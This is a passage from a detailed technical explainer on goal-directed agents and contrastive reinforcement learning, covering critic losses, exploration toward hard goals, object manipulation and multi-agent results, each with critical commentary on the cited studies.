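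Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Nobody had given it the goal of collecting keys. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make this a weak example of a model having a goal of its own.

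To look for represented goals, the researchers trained probes, small networks that try to read a piece of information from a larger network's internal activity. The probes located the goal roughly, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the map the probes recovered, so the model may often have been moving sensibly towards where it represented the goal. Some of these matches will be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, and a wrong map will sometimes make a wrong move look right.

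A probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information, but the model may not use it. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all the layers at once, at certain positions in the text. They do not claim to have found the goal that steers the model.

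*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes and interventions to study the internal plans of a reinforcement learning agent, which is closer to the robots here. However, neither agent learned without rewards, so this work shows more about how to look for goals in a reward-free agent than about what one would find.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an agent must represent its goal internally. A mouse might reliably reach cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights couldn't tell which task a network had learned. The mouse example is the stronger argument, because raw weights are hard to compare between networks, and the classifier's failure is only weak evidence about whether a goal can be identified from an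 agent's activity while it is pursuing something.

### A thermostat, a robot and a curious agent

The definitions differ on simple cases. The table compares a thermostat, a goal-conditioned robot that has finished training, and a curious agent that is still learning and has no target state.

| Test | Thermostat | Trained robot | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal predicts it better than a simple rule | About equally well | Yes, if the observer knows the target | Yes, if "something new" counts as a goal |
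| MEG | Maximal for temperature | High if the utility includes the instruction | High for novelty, low for position |
| It adapts if its actions have different effects | No | Usually not | Yes |
| It achieves many goals on request | Only temperatures | Yes, one state at a time | No |

A thermostat gets the maximum score on MEG because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" predicts every time it switches on or off. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers.

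The robot fails in the same way if someone swaps the wires to its left and right motors. It does respond to a new target, but that changes its instructions, not what its actions do. Further training would correct the problem. For a robot like this, "goal-directed" fairly describes the training process, but it fairly describes the trained policy only as long as the world stays much as it was during training.

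The curious agent seeks novelty rather than a particular place. Suppose that from B it always steps to whichever neighbouring cell it has visited less often, and that this cell is A half the time. The same calculation as for the obedient robot gives a score of 0 for a utility over cells and 0.69 for a utility over novelty. If somebody locks the door to A, the agent can learn that pressing "left" no longer leads to anything new and try something else, so it passes the causal test that the trained robot fails.

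Novelty is also the agent's own goal in the sense above, since the agent pursues it without being asked, even though a designer chose its training signal. Different cells become novel as the agent explores, so the places it has been heading for would be a poor guide to where it will go next.

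## Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a goal-conditioned agent using a critic that works as a classifier. Given a state, an action and several candidate states, the critic learns to identify the candidate that the agent later reached. The actor then chooses actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and Wang and colleagues used it to train a humanoid that learned to vault over walls.

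### From relabelled failures to a classifier

In 1993 the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling described agents that learn to reach any of many goal states. A failed trip to C that ends in B is still a correct example of how to reach B. Hindsight relabelling uses such failures by replacing the goal in the agent's records with a state it reached later. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues popularised the idea as "hindsight experience replay", which treats the relabelled records as successes and trains an ordinary reward-based algorithm on them.

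Relabelling can also produce useless successes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic on a task in which a robot arm has to push a puck to a target, and soft actor-critic did worse there with relabelling than without it. An untrained arm rarely touches the puck, so the puck usually ends where it began and the agent meets the relabelled goal by doing nothing.

C-learning, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine published in 2021, replaced the reward with a classifier that distinguishes future states from random ones. It still passed information backwards one step at a time, much as Q-learning does in the corridor. Contrastive RL keeps the classifier but compares each action directly with states that came later in the same trajectory. It is simpler than C-learning and performed about as well. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that their result shows that relabelling, which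 people had treated as an add-on, is a complete learning algorithm by itself.

### One round of training

1. The agent receives a goal, acts for an episode and stores the trajectory in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm picks a state s from the buffer, together with the action a that the agent took there.
3. It draws a number of steps k from a geometric distribution, in which k has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. The state k steps later is the true future state.
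4. It borrows false future states from the other examples in the batch, which mostly come from other trajectories.
5. One network, an encoder, turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns each candidate g into a vector ψ(g). The critic's score f(s, a, g) measures how well the two vectors match. Training raises the score of the true future state relative to the false ones.
6. Training also shifts the actor towards actions with higher scores for the goal it receives.

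The agent then collects new trajectories with the improved actor, and the cycle repeats. In step 6, the actor trains on many goals besides the one it was most recently given. Eysenbach and colleagues used random states from the buffer as goals, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues used states that came later in the same trajectory.

The geometric distribution gives each delay the same weight as the occupancy measure does, so the true future states are samples from the occupancy measure conditioned on s and a. With γ = 0.99, they are 100 steps ahead on average.

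The usual loss for the critic is InfoNCE. For a batch of N examples, it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

where gᵢ is the true future state for example i, and the sum over j runs over all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right answer. Suppose there are three candidates, and the critic gives the true one a score of 2 and the others 0. The fraction is then 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. A critic that gave all three the same score would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10.

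The main version in the 2022 paper used a simpler loss that trains the model to classify each candidate separately as true or false, with InfoNCE as a variant. Both worked, but InfoNCE or something close to it has since become standard.

*ViSA* (2026), a later extension of contrastive RL, points out that minimising the InfoNCE loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the current state-action pair and the future state. The bound is log N minus the loss, where N is the batch size, so with a batch of 256 it cannot exceed 8 bits, however predictable the future is.

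### What the score means

Suppose a critic had unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. What score would it give? Write p(g | s, a) for the probability that g is the true future state after s and a, and p(g) for the probability of drawing g as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the true one is

[ p(gᵢ | s, a) / p(gᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(gⱼ | s, a) / p(gⱼ) ]

This has the same form as the fraction in the loss, with exp f in place of each ratio. The loss is smallest when the critic's probabilities equal the correct ones, which they do if

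f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

The score therefore compares how likely the goal is after this action with how likely it is in general. Suppose the agent is choosing between two actions, after which the probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.02 and 0.08, and the goal's overall probability is 0.04. The scores are ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.69 and ln(0.08/0.04) = +0.69. If the overall probability were 0.01 instead, the scores would be 0.69 and 2.08. The second action scores 1.39 higher in both cases. The term log p(g) doesn't affect the choice of action because it doesn't depend on the action.

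Contrastive reinforcement learning avoids estimating probabilities directly, which is hard when a goal consists of many numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with one that does estimate them directly. The direct method did best on a maze task whose goals were two coordinates, but only the contrastive agent solved the hardest robot-arm task, moving an object from one bin to another.

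In the corridor, the critic can learn something useful even from aimless behaviour. Suppose the goal is C and the agent has always chosen its moves by coin toss, spending equal time in each cell. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies of C and the ideal scores are as follows.

| Cell | Occupancy of C after "left" | Score | Occupancy of C after "right" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.254 | −0.27 | 0.310 | −0.07 |
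| B | 0.254 | −0.27 | 0.436 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.310 | −0.07 | 0.436 | +0.27 |

"Right" has the higher score in every cell, so an actor that follows the scores goes straight to C and stays there, although the agent has never tried to reach C.

One round is rarely enough in larger problems. The scores in the table describe what happens if the agent takes one action and then goes back to tossing coins. More generally, the critic describes the average behaviour in the buffer, which the agent produced while pursuing many different goals, rather than what would happen if it pursued this goal from now on. Each round can improve the policy, but the critic then needs new data from the improved policy.

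Eysenbach and colleagues proved that a round of training cannot make the policy much worse, and approximately improves it, if there are finitely many states and actions and the critic is perfect. The proof also requires discarding trajectories that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. This filter sometimes hurt performance, so they left it out of their main experiments, and the guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm that people use.

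### A loophole in the loss

The formula for f* is one of many solutions, because the loss allows any extra term that depends only on the state and action. For example, adding 2 to every candidate's score for a particular state and action multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction in the loss by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same.

This term could lead the actor to choose the wrong action. In the example above, suppose the critic adds 2 to all scores for the worse action. That action's score for the goal rises from −0.69 to 1.31, which is higher than the better action's 0.69. The critic is still a perfect classifier, but the actor now chooses the action with a 0.02 chance of reaching the goal.

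To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty to the InfoNCE loss:

β × ( log Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )²

The expression in brackets is called LogSumExp. For ideal scores and a large batch, it roughly equals log N plus the arbitrary term. Penalising its square pushes that term towards the same value for every action, which restores the correct ranking of actions. Eysenbach and colleagues set β to 0.01. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call the penalty essential and set β to 0.1.

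Another remedy is "backward" InfoNCE, where the task is to identify which of several state-action pairs led to a given goal, rather than which of several states followed an action. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) shows that the arbitrary term then depends only on the goal, so it can't change the choice of action. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use both directions together and keep the penalty.

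### Inner products and distances

The critic needs a rule for comparing its two vectors. Eysenbach and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Many later agents use the negative distance instead:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖₂

Suppose φ is (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "left", and ψ is (0.9, 0.1) for the goal. The inner products are 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "left", and the negative distances are −0.14 and −1.27, so both rules favour "right". A negative distance cannot reach the ideal score of +0.69, but this doesn't matter because all the scores can shift down by the same amount.

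Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign before the distance in their formula, which is almost certainly a misprint. As written, the formula would make training push each action's vector away from the states the action leads to. They used the code of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, whose main text has the same error but whose appendix includes the minus sign. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same code and also includes the minus sign.

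The choice of rule for comparing vectors affects the agent's behaviour. Across five tasks, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that inner products and distances both did much better than cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Agents with the ordinary distance also stayed near the goal much longer than the others. Squaring the distance made them worse, possibly because squared distances break the triangle inequality, the principle that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. No rule was best on every task, and distances did poorly on the puck-pushing task.

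### Contrastive agents against hand-written rewards

Most early comparisons tested contrastive agents against sparse-reward agents, which are easy to outperform. A fairer test is against an agent with a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz et al., 2026) makes this comparison with a new variant, CPPO.

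CPPO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns only from fresh data and limits how far each update can move the policy. It has no replay buffer, so its critic isn't trained on data from older, less capable policies. For each action, CPPO computes an advantage, which is the critic's score for that action minus the average score of the actions the policy might have taken. If "right" scores −0.5, "left" scores −1.5 and the policy picks each half the time, the average is −1. The advantages are +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left", so PPO makes "right" more likely.

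Osman and colleagues tested CPPO on 18 tasks from five collections. It did significantly better than earlier contrastive methods on 14 tasks, and matched or beat PPO with hand-written rewards on 12. The scores below are scaled from 0 to 1 within each collection, so they are not raw success rates.

| Tasks | CPPO | Earlier contrastive methods | CPPO against PPO with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid rooms with keys and doors | 0.995 | 0.702 | About equal |
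| Team battles | 0.956 | 0.840 | About equal |
| Teams drawing paths on a grid | 0.955 | 0.909 | Better |
| Wheeled robots among obstacles | 0.692 | 0.626 | Worse |
| Simulated arms and four-legged robots | 0.806 | 0.916 | Worse |

CPPO did best where agents choose from a short list of actions, and fell behind where they set continuous quantities such as the torque of a joint. In the continuous case, it has to estimate the average score from a sample of actions. Osman and colleagues suspect this makes the advantages noisy, but they didn't test it.

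CPPO's lead over PPO was clearest on the path-drawing task, in which each agent must connect two cells without crossing another agent's path. With three agents on a 5 by 5 grid, both methods won about 91% of episodes. With 10 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, CPPO won 46.2% and PPO 39.3%. With 23 agents on a 15 by 15 grid, CPPO won 10.7% and PPO 0.6%.

These results are weaker evidence for reward-free learning than they first appear. On the path-drawing task, each CPPO agent received its distance to its target cell, and its goal was to make that distance 0 rather than to match a picture of the finished grid. In the room with a locked door, the goal was to bring a hand-made progress score to 1. The score combined the distance from the key to the door with the distance from the agent to the exit. Designing such a score involves much of the work of designing a dense reward. PPO, by contrast, received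 a nearly sparse reward in the grid rooms, with 1 for success and tiny penalties for each step and each bump into a wall.

Osman and colleagues also compared seven reward designs and seven goal designs across two tasks. Performance varied far more between rewards than between goals, and they conclude that a poorly designed goal hurts performance less than a poorly designed reward. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because on the path-drawing task the least informative reward was 0 until every agent had connected, while the least informative goal still included the fraction of agents that had connected.

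### Why pushing and grasping are harder

Contrastive agents have had more trouble moving objects than moving themselves. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, attribute this to contact. When a robot walks towards a target, nearly every action changes its position, which is what the goal is about. When it has to move a puck, nothing it does affects the puck until it touches it:

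- Without contact, the puck's next position depends only on its current position and motion.
- During contact, it also depends on where the robot is and what it does.

The robot rarely touches the puck at first, so in most true future states the puck has not moved. The probability of the puck being at the goal is then nearly the same after every action, and the scores give the actor little help in choosing between actions. Hindsight relabelling fails on the puck-pushing task for the same reason. Errors about contact can also persist. If the critic wrongly predicts how a hit changes a sliding puck's path, the error carries over to later positions, and the robot cannot correct it because it can no longer reach the puck.

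Shen and colleagues changed only how the algorithm picks true future states. Their method favours moments when the distance between the robot and the object is close to a threshold at which contact is likely. They compared it with ordinary contrastive RL and with a version that also draws several examples from each trajectory but ignores contact.

| Task | Ordinary contrastive RL | Several examples per trajectory | The same, favouring contact |
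|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 26.6% | 30.5% | 57.0% |
| Push | 69.9% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Sweep into a hole | 80.5% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Insert a peg | 43.0% | 36.7% | 43.8% |
| Air hockey, real robot | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Agents trained on sparse rewards succeeded in at most 2% of episodes on the four simulated tasks, far less often than even ordinary contrastive RL. The large gain on picking up and placing fits the explanation, since random movements sometimes push an object to the right place but almost never grasp and carry one. Peg insertion fits less well, because it also requires careful contact but hardly improved. The air hockey agents had trained in simulation, and 20 shots per method is a small sample. The method also requires a person to specify one more thing, the contact threshold.

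The actor may be part of the problem, as well as the critic. Swaminathan and colleagues found that plain contrastive RL succeeded in only 4.4%, 28.8% and 12.5% of episodes on three versions of the pushing task. They then replaced the goal's raw coordinates in the actor's input with the direction and distance from the current state to the goal in the critic's representation space. Success rose to 74.2%, 69.0% and 54.1%, with the same critic loss and no special attention to contact. An equally large actor given the raw coordinates succeeded in only 4.7% of episodes on the first version, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The critic had apparently learned something about pushing that the ordinary actor didn't use. But a better actor also collects better data, so the critic probably improved as well. The change didn't help a four-legged robot that had to push a ball.

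Long tasks are also difficult because the final goal may be too remote for the scores to guide the next action. Deeper networks help with some arm tasks, and Park and colleagues added planning. Their agent represents states as points on a sphere and learns a rotation that models the typical change from one stage of a task to the next. To plan, it applies the rotation different numbers of times to the current state and favours the number that brings the result closest to the goal. It then places that many stages along an arc from the current state to the goal and pursues one of the intermediate points, without training a separate planning network. A nearby goal may need no intermediate points, while a tower of cubes needs several. Performance fell substantially when the researchers fixed the number in advance.

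In simulation, the agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. On the eight-cube task, agents using established exploration methods never reached the goal in a billion steps.

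## How agents explore toward a goal they have never reached

A contrastive critic learns from states that the agent has reached. Until the agent reaches its goal, the critic has no true example of it, so its score for the goal is little better than a guess. Researchers usually get around this by having the agent practise on easier goals, which somebody has to choose. Liu and colleagues instead had their agent pursue the same hard goal whenever it collected data.

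The agents learned four tasks that random behaviour never solved, although the researchers had expected the method to fail. They reasoned that the critic would give "bogus values" for a goal the agent had never seen, so the actor would learn nothing useful from it, and that nothing in the method encouraged the agent to explore.

### One hard goal

Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. The researchers ran each task with five random seeds and gave the agent one observation of the finished state. The algorithm was ordinary contrastive RL with small networks (two hidden layers of 256 units), except that the agent always pursued the finished state when it acted. The actor still trained on many goals, taken from states the agent had reached.

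To see how difficult the tasks were, Liu and colleagues ran a random policy for 75 million steps on each arm task and 40 million steps in the maze, and it never succeeded.

| Task | Random policy | Contrastive agent's first success (average over seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | None in 600,000 attempts | After 3,197 attempts |
| Block into bin | None in 600,000 attempts | After 9,329 attempts |
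| Peg into hole | None in 600,000 attempts | After 15,895 attempts |
| Spiral maze | None in 400,000 attempts | After 11,724 attempts |

If random behaviour had even a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, 600,000 attempts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one success. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the arm's first successes, especially since every seed went on to solve the arm tasks.

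The hard-goal agent also did considerably better than one that collected data for a range of human-chosen goals, from easy to hard. The two did about equally well on an easy goal near the start of the spiral.

Other algorithms given the same single goal almost never reached it. They included soft actor-critic with sparse rewards, with hindsight relabelling and with dense rewards, and a method that generates halfway subgoals. The subgoal method made some progress in the spiral. Other researchers have solved these arm tasks with dense rewards, so the dense-reward failure shows only that soft actor-critic did badly with these settings and this amount of training.

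### Skills before success

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agent at regular intervals and watched what each one did. In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. Some of its behaviour along the way had no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over and pushing the block far from its target.

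Two measurements also suggest that the agent's exploration is orderly, though people watching a robot can easily see more order than there is. The researchers divided the object's possible positions into small cells and counted how many the agent had visited. The count grew quickly at first and levelled off as the agent began to succeed, although the algorithm has no schedule for exploring less. In the lid task, they also changed one coordinate at a time and measured how far the critic's vector moved. Early in training, it moved more when they changed the lid's position on the table. Later, it moved more when they changed the lid's height, which is harder for the agent to change.

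Agents trained with different random seeds learned different solutions. In the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it over, while another gripped it, lifted it and gently let it drop. A third used either method, depending on whether the block started near the wall.

The trained agents could also cope with some disturbance. In the lid and peg tasks, the researchers shifted the object by up to 5 centimetres along each axis, either at the start of an attempt or partway through. Success remained high after early shifts but fell more after late ones. The hard-goal agents beat those trained on a range of goals in three of the four tests, perhaps because they had seen more varied situations. An agent that dropped the peg could bend down and pick it up again. So the policies respond to the object's position and don't just replay a fixed movement. None of these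 tests examined whether the agents could adapt when their actions had different effects, which is a stronger property.

### What the method needs

Training the actor only on the target goal made performance worse on the bin task. This is evidence against the explanation that the agent does well because it concentrates all its training on that goal. The agent apparently benefits from learning to reach the states along the way, even though it never sets out for them.

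The form of the critic matters too. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual critic, which computes two separate vectors, with a "monolithic" one, a single network that takes all the inputs together and outputs a score. With this critic, the hard-goal agent did worse than the agent with a range of goals, the reverse of the usual result. The monolithic critic needed so much memory that they had to cut the batch size from 256 to 32, so these runs aren't directly comparable with the main ones. But both agents used the smaller batch size, so the reversal is still informative.

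### Teams with a shared goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the critic. In simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft, each unit saw only part of the field and chose its own actions, but the whole team had a single goal, which was to bring the enemy units' total health to 0. All the units shared one policy network, and the critic learned which actions by one unit tended to come before which results for the team.

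The table gives the highest average win rate at any point in training. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, here received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

| Battle | Contrastive team | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 marines | 94% | 36% |
| 8 marines against 8 marines | 84% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% |

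Adding three kinds of random noise to MAPPO produced no wins in the battle with stalkers and zealots on each side. MAPPO did much better when unit types and starting positions varied at random, outperforming the contrastive team in battles with five units but doing worse than that team in battles with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that this variation provided some of the exploration MAPPO needed.

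The comparison somewhat favours the contrastive team, because MAPPO was trained without the benchmark's usual reward for damaging individual enemies. The contrastive critic still had information about partial progress, since every hit lowers the enemy's total health. A team that has seen totals of 80, 50 and 20 has a good idea of which direction 0 lies in, even though it has never seen 0. The goal didn't have to be this hand-picked total. In one battle, the team did even better when the goal was a complete observation, with the enemy's health set to 0 and everything else copied from an arbitrary earlier moment, though that observation still included enemy health.

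The units first fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies, and by 4 million steps they were retreating while firing and concentrating their fire on one target. Nimonkar and colleagues report that the units had tried several distinct strategies by 2 million steps without winning. But at least one run must have won earlier, since their figures give an average win rate of 8% after 1 million steps.

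In a repeat of the critic test with everything else unchanged, the team with separate vectors won 82% of its battles after 8 million steps, and the team with a monolithic critic won 31%. Separate vectors therefore help a lot, but an agent can learn something without them. A team that only imitated the actions that had led to each result won 38%, and had been ahead at 4 million steps, with 33% against 18%.

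Nimonkar and colleagues also treated a single robot as a team of agents, one for each limb. A four-legged robot controlled this way spent about 271 of 1,000 steps at its target, compared with 235 when one policy controlled the whole body. That difference was about as large as the variation between runs. A humanoid spent only 3 steps at its target, compared with 0.2 with a single policy.

### Goal similarity as a hidden reward

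Liu and colleagues didn't know why two vectors should make an agent explore. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation based on goal similarity, the inner product ψ(s)·ψ(g) between the critic's vector for a state and its vector for the goal. They scale all vectors to length 1, so the similarity is 1 when the two vectors are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

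On this account, the actor heads for states that look like the goal, and the critic keeps changing which states those are. States on failed paths come to look less like the goal, so the agent tries somewhere else. Once a path succeeds, its states come to look more like the goal, so the agent takes it again.

Their Theorem 1 covers the actor. It assumes that training has made the vector for a state and action equal to the average vector of the states that follow, weighted by the occupancy measure:

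φ(s, a) = E[ψ(future state)]

Taking the inner product with ψ(g) on both sides and writing out the occupancy measure (counting the starting state) gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) × E[ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …]

The left-hand side is the score that the actor maximises, along with a bonus for randomness. The right-hand side is a discounted sum of goal similarities, so maximising the score amounts to maximising a reward equal to the goal similarity of each state the agent visits. The score may be a worthless estimate of the chance of reaching the goal, but it still steers the agent toward states with high goal similarity.

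The theorem depends on the assumption. Bastankhah and colleagues prove the assumption for data in which no two trajectories share a state. They also prove it, up to a positive factor that doesn't affect the choice of action, for vectors spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Trajectories in a maze often share states, so the theorem is at best an approximation there.

### Why failed paths stop looking like the goal

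Before training, the critic gives nearly the same vector to every state in the maze, so every state's vector is close to the goal's. Suppose each vector is c times the goal's vector plus a perpendicular part specific to that state. Since the vectors have length 1, the perpendicular part has squared length 1 − c².

The critic has to score true pairs of actions and future states above false ones. At best, the two vectors in a true pair are identical and score 1, while those in a false pair share only the goal's part, of size c, and score c². The gap between these scores is 0.19 when c = 0.9 and 1 when c = 0. Training shrinks the part that every vector shares with the goal, because it doesn't help the critic tell states apart and takes up length that could.

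Theorem 2 makes this precise under the following assumptions:

- The goal's vector stays the same throughout, and the goal doesn't appear in the data.
- All the other vectors start as c times the goal's vector plus independent random noise, with the same c for every one.
- The vectors have many dimensions, the batches are large and the learning rate is small.
- Training adjusts each vector directly, without a neural network, and rescales it to length 1 after every step.

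With high probability, training then ends with every visited state at a goal similarity of 0.

Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a true future state for every state on the path there, so training pulls those states' vectors towards the goal's vector. No theorem guarantees that these states will end up with high goal similarity, but they did in Bastankhah and colleagues' experiments.

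### Mazes and towers without neural networks

To find out whether neural networks were responsible, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version of the agent without them. It stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state and is given the state that each action leads to. It favours actions that lead to states with high goal similarity, with some randomness. In the three-cell corridor from earlier, suppose the agent is in B, A has a similarity of 0.2 because the agent has often been there, and C still has 0.9. If the probability of each step is proportional to exp(similarity / 0.5), the agent goes to C 80% of the time.

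They tested it on a four-room maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the puzzle, they tracked the correlation between how often the agent visited a state and how similar that state was to the goal. As the theory predicts, the correlation turned negative before the agent first solved the puzzle and positive afterwards.

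The agent also explored when its goal was a random vector that matched no state. The room where it started was the first to lose its similarity to the goal, and the last room the agent reached was the last to lose it.

In another test, a table with a separate number for every pair of states replaced the vectors. The agent then needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. The table does worse because no training example contains the goal before the first success, so the goal's entries do not change and the agent learns nothing about where to look. With vectors, each change to a state's vector also changes that state's similarity to the goal, even when the goal is not in the data.

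Bastankhah and colleagues credit "low-rank representations", meaning that short vectors generate the whole table of similarities. Their test doesn't quite show this. With three disks the puzzle has only 27 states, so 16 numbers per state isn't much of a compression, and Theorem 2 assumes vectors with many dimensions. The test does show that each state needs one vector that is used in all its comparisons. Varying the length of the vectors could show whether they also have to be short.

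### Changing what looks like the goal

If goal similarity drives the agent, changing that similarity should change where the agent goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with the neural-network version in a continuous four-room maze. They gave a patch of floor in one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently detoured to the patch even when it reached the real goal.

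When partly trained agents were moved to new starting positions closer to the goal, they went to the nearest region that their critic scored as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the real goal.

The safety-aware variant also uses similarity to the goal, but to keep the agent away from danger. The researchers gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's vector, for a similarity of −1. The agent avoided that room during and after training, and found another route to the goal. The researchers didn't have to write a penalty, but they did have to specify which room was dangerous.

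This discourages the agent from entering the room but does not prevent it. By Theorem 1, the change amounts to a reward of −1 for each step in the room. Suppose the similarity is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99. A 20-step route that spends steps 6 to 15 in the forbidden room is then worth 72.8, while a safe 40-step detour is worth 66.9, so an agent that maximises this total should cut through the room. The experiment's result is encouraging, but it came from a small maze with a convenient way round. A real robot working around I-beams and human hands would need a firmer guarantee.

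### Does this explain the original agent?

The analysis describes an agent that scales its vectors to length 1, which Liu and colleagues' original agent didn't do. Theorem 2 depends on this scaling. In its proof, the training update doesn't change the part of each vector that points towards the goal. That part shrinks only because the rest of the vector grows and the whole vector is then rescaled. Without rescaling, the proof doesn't show that goal similarity falls.

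The LogSumExp penalty in the original agent's loss may have had the same effect. It discourages high scores across the board, and a part shared by every vector produces such scores. This is a guess, and running the same agent with and without rescaling could test it. The lengths that rescaling removes also carried information. Early in training on the bin task, the original critic had longer vectors for positions at the walls and floor of the bins, which the arm can't pass through. But rescaling doesn't prevent exploration in difficult tasks, since the tower-building agent of Park and colleagues also places its vectors on a sphere.

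The assumption that the goal's vector stays fixed is also doubtful. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so training on one state can change the vectors of others, including the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues consider the assumption realistic when the agent is far from the goal and the network is flexible enough. It is least realistic when the agent is close to the goal but has not yet reached it. They also acknowledge that the symmetrical starting conditions no longer hold once the agent enters a new room, although the similarity of visited rooms still kept falling in their simulations.

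There is some evidence from the robot arm. On the bin task, Bastankhah and colleagues saw the hand move towards regions with high goal similarity. The similarity of those regions then fell, and the hand moved elsewhere. This evidence is only correlational, because they intervened on the agent's representations in the maze but not on the arm's.

Goals that can't be reached are a harder test. In the simplified four-room maze, an agent with an unreachable goal explored widely until nothing looked like the goal any more, and then wandered at random, as the theory predicts. But when Liu and colleagues gave their original agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored. If its critic had steadily lowered the goal similarity of the place where it was stuck, it should have moved on. It may have stayed because the network gave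 nearby states similar vectors, so the goal's vector moved along with those of its neighbours.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a contrastive agent stalled partway through a large maze. After training, its critic rated some regions the agent had never visited as similar to the goal. The paper warns against treating this as the cause of the failure, because the actor receives the goal itself, not the critic's vectors. The case does show that an agent won't always go to regions its critic rates as similar to the goal.

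I would not call the explanation wrong on this evidence.

It accounts well for the simplified agent and for the interventions in the maze, and less well for the original agent when it gets stuck.

### Exploration or the pursuit of a goal

An agent that explores for the sake of exploring goes to whatever is new, whereas the contrastive agent with a hard goal seems to go where the goal might be and rule out the places where it isn't. R-MAX, a classical algorithm, works similarly. It assumes that every unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward, then corrects the assumption after visiting the state. R-MAX has been proved to explore efficiently, but Bastankhah and colleagues have no such proof for the contrastive agent.

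The two descriptions predict different behaviour when a place is new but doesn't look like the goal. In one simulation, Bastankhah and colleagues set the vectors for two small patches of the maze at right angles to the goal's. After 9,000 episodes, the hard-goal agent still avoided these patches, although they were new to it. An agent that pursued a random goal in each episode visited them. Its critic never brought goal similarity down to 0 across the maze, and the agent often got trapped in small areas that still looked slightly more like the goal than their surroundings.

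A second experiment added a distraction, a number that changed at random whenever the agent was in one room. An agent with a novelty bonus visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and number, while the hard-goal agent visited 36%. Without the distraction, the hard-goal agent covered slightly more of the maze than the novelty-bonus agent (90% against 82%), so it wasn't simply less active.

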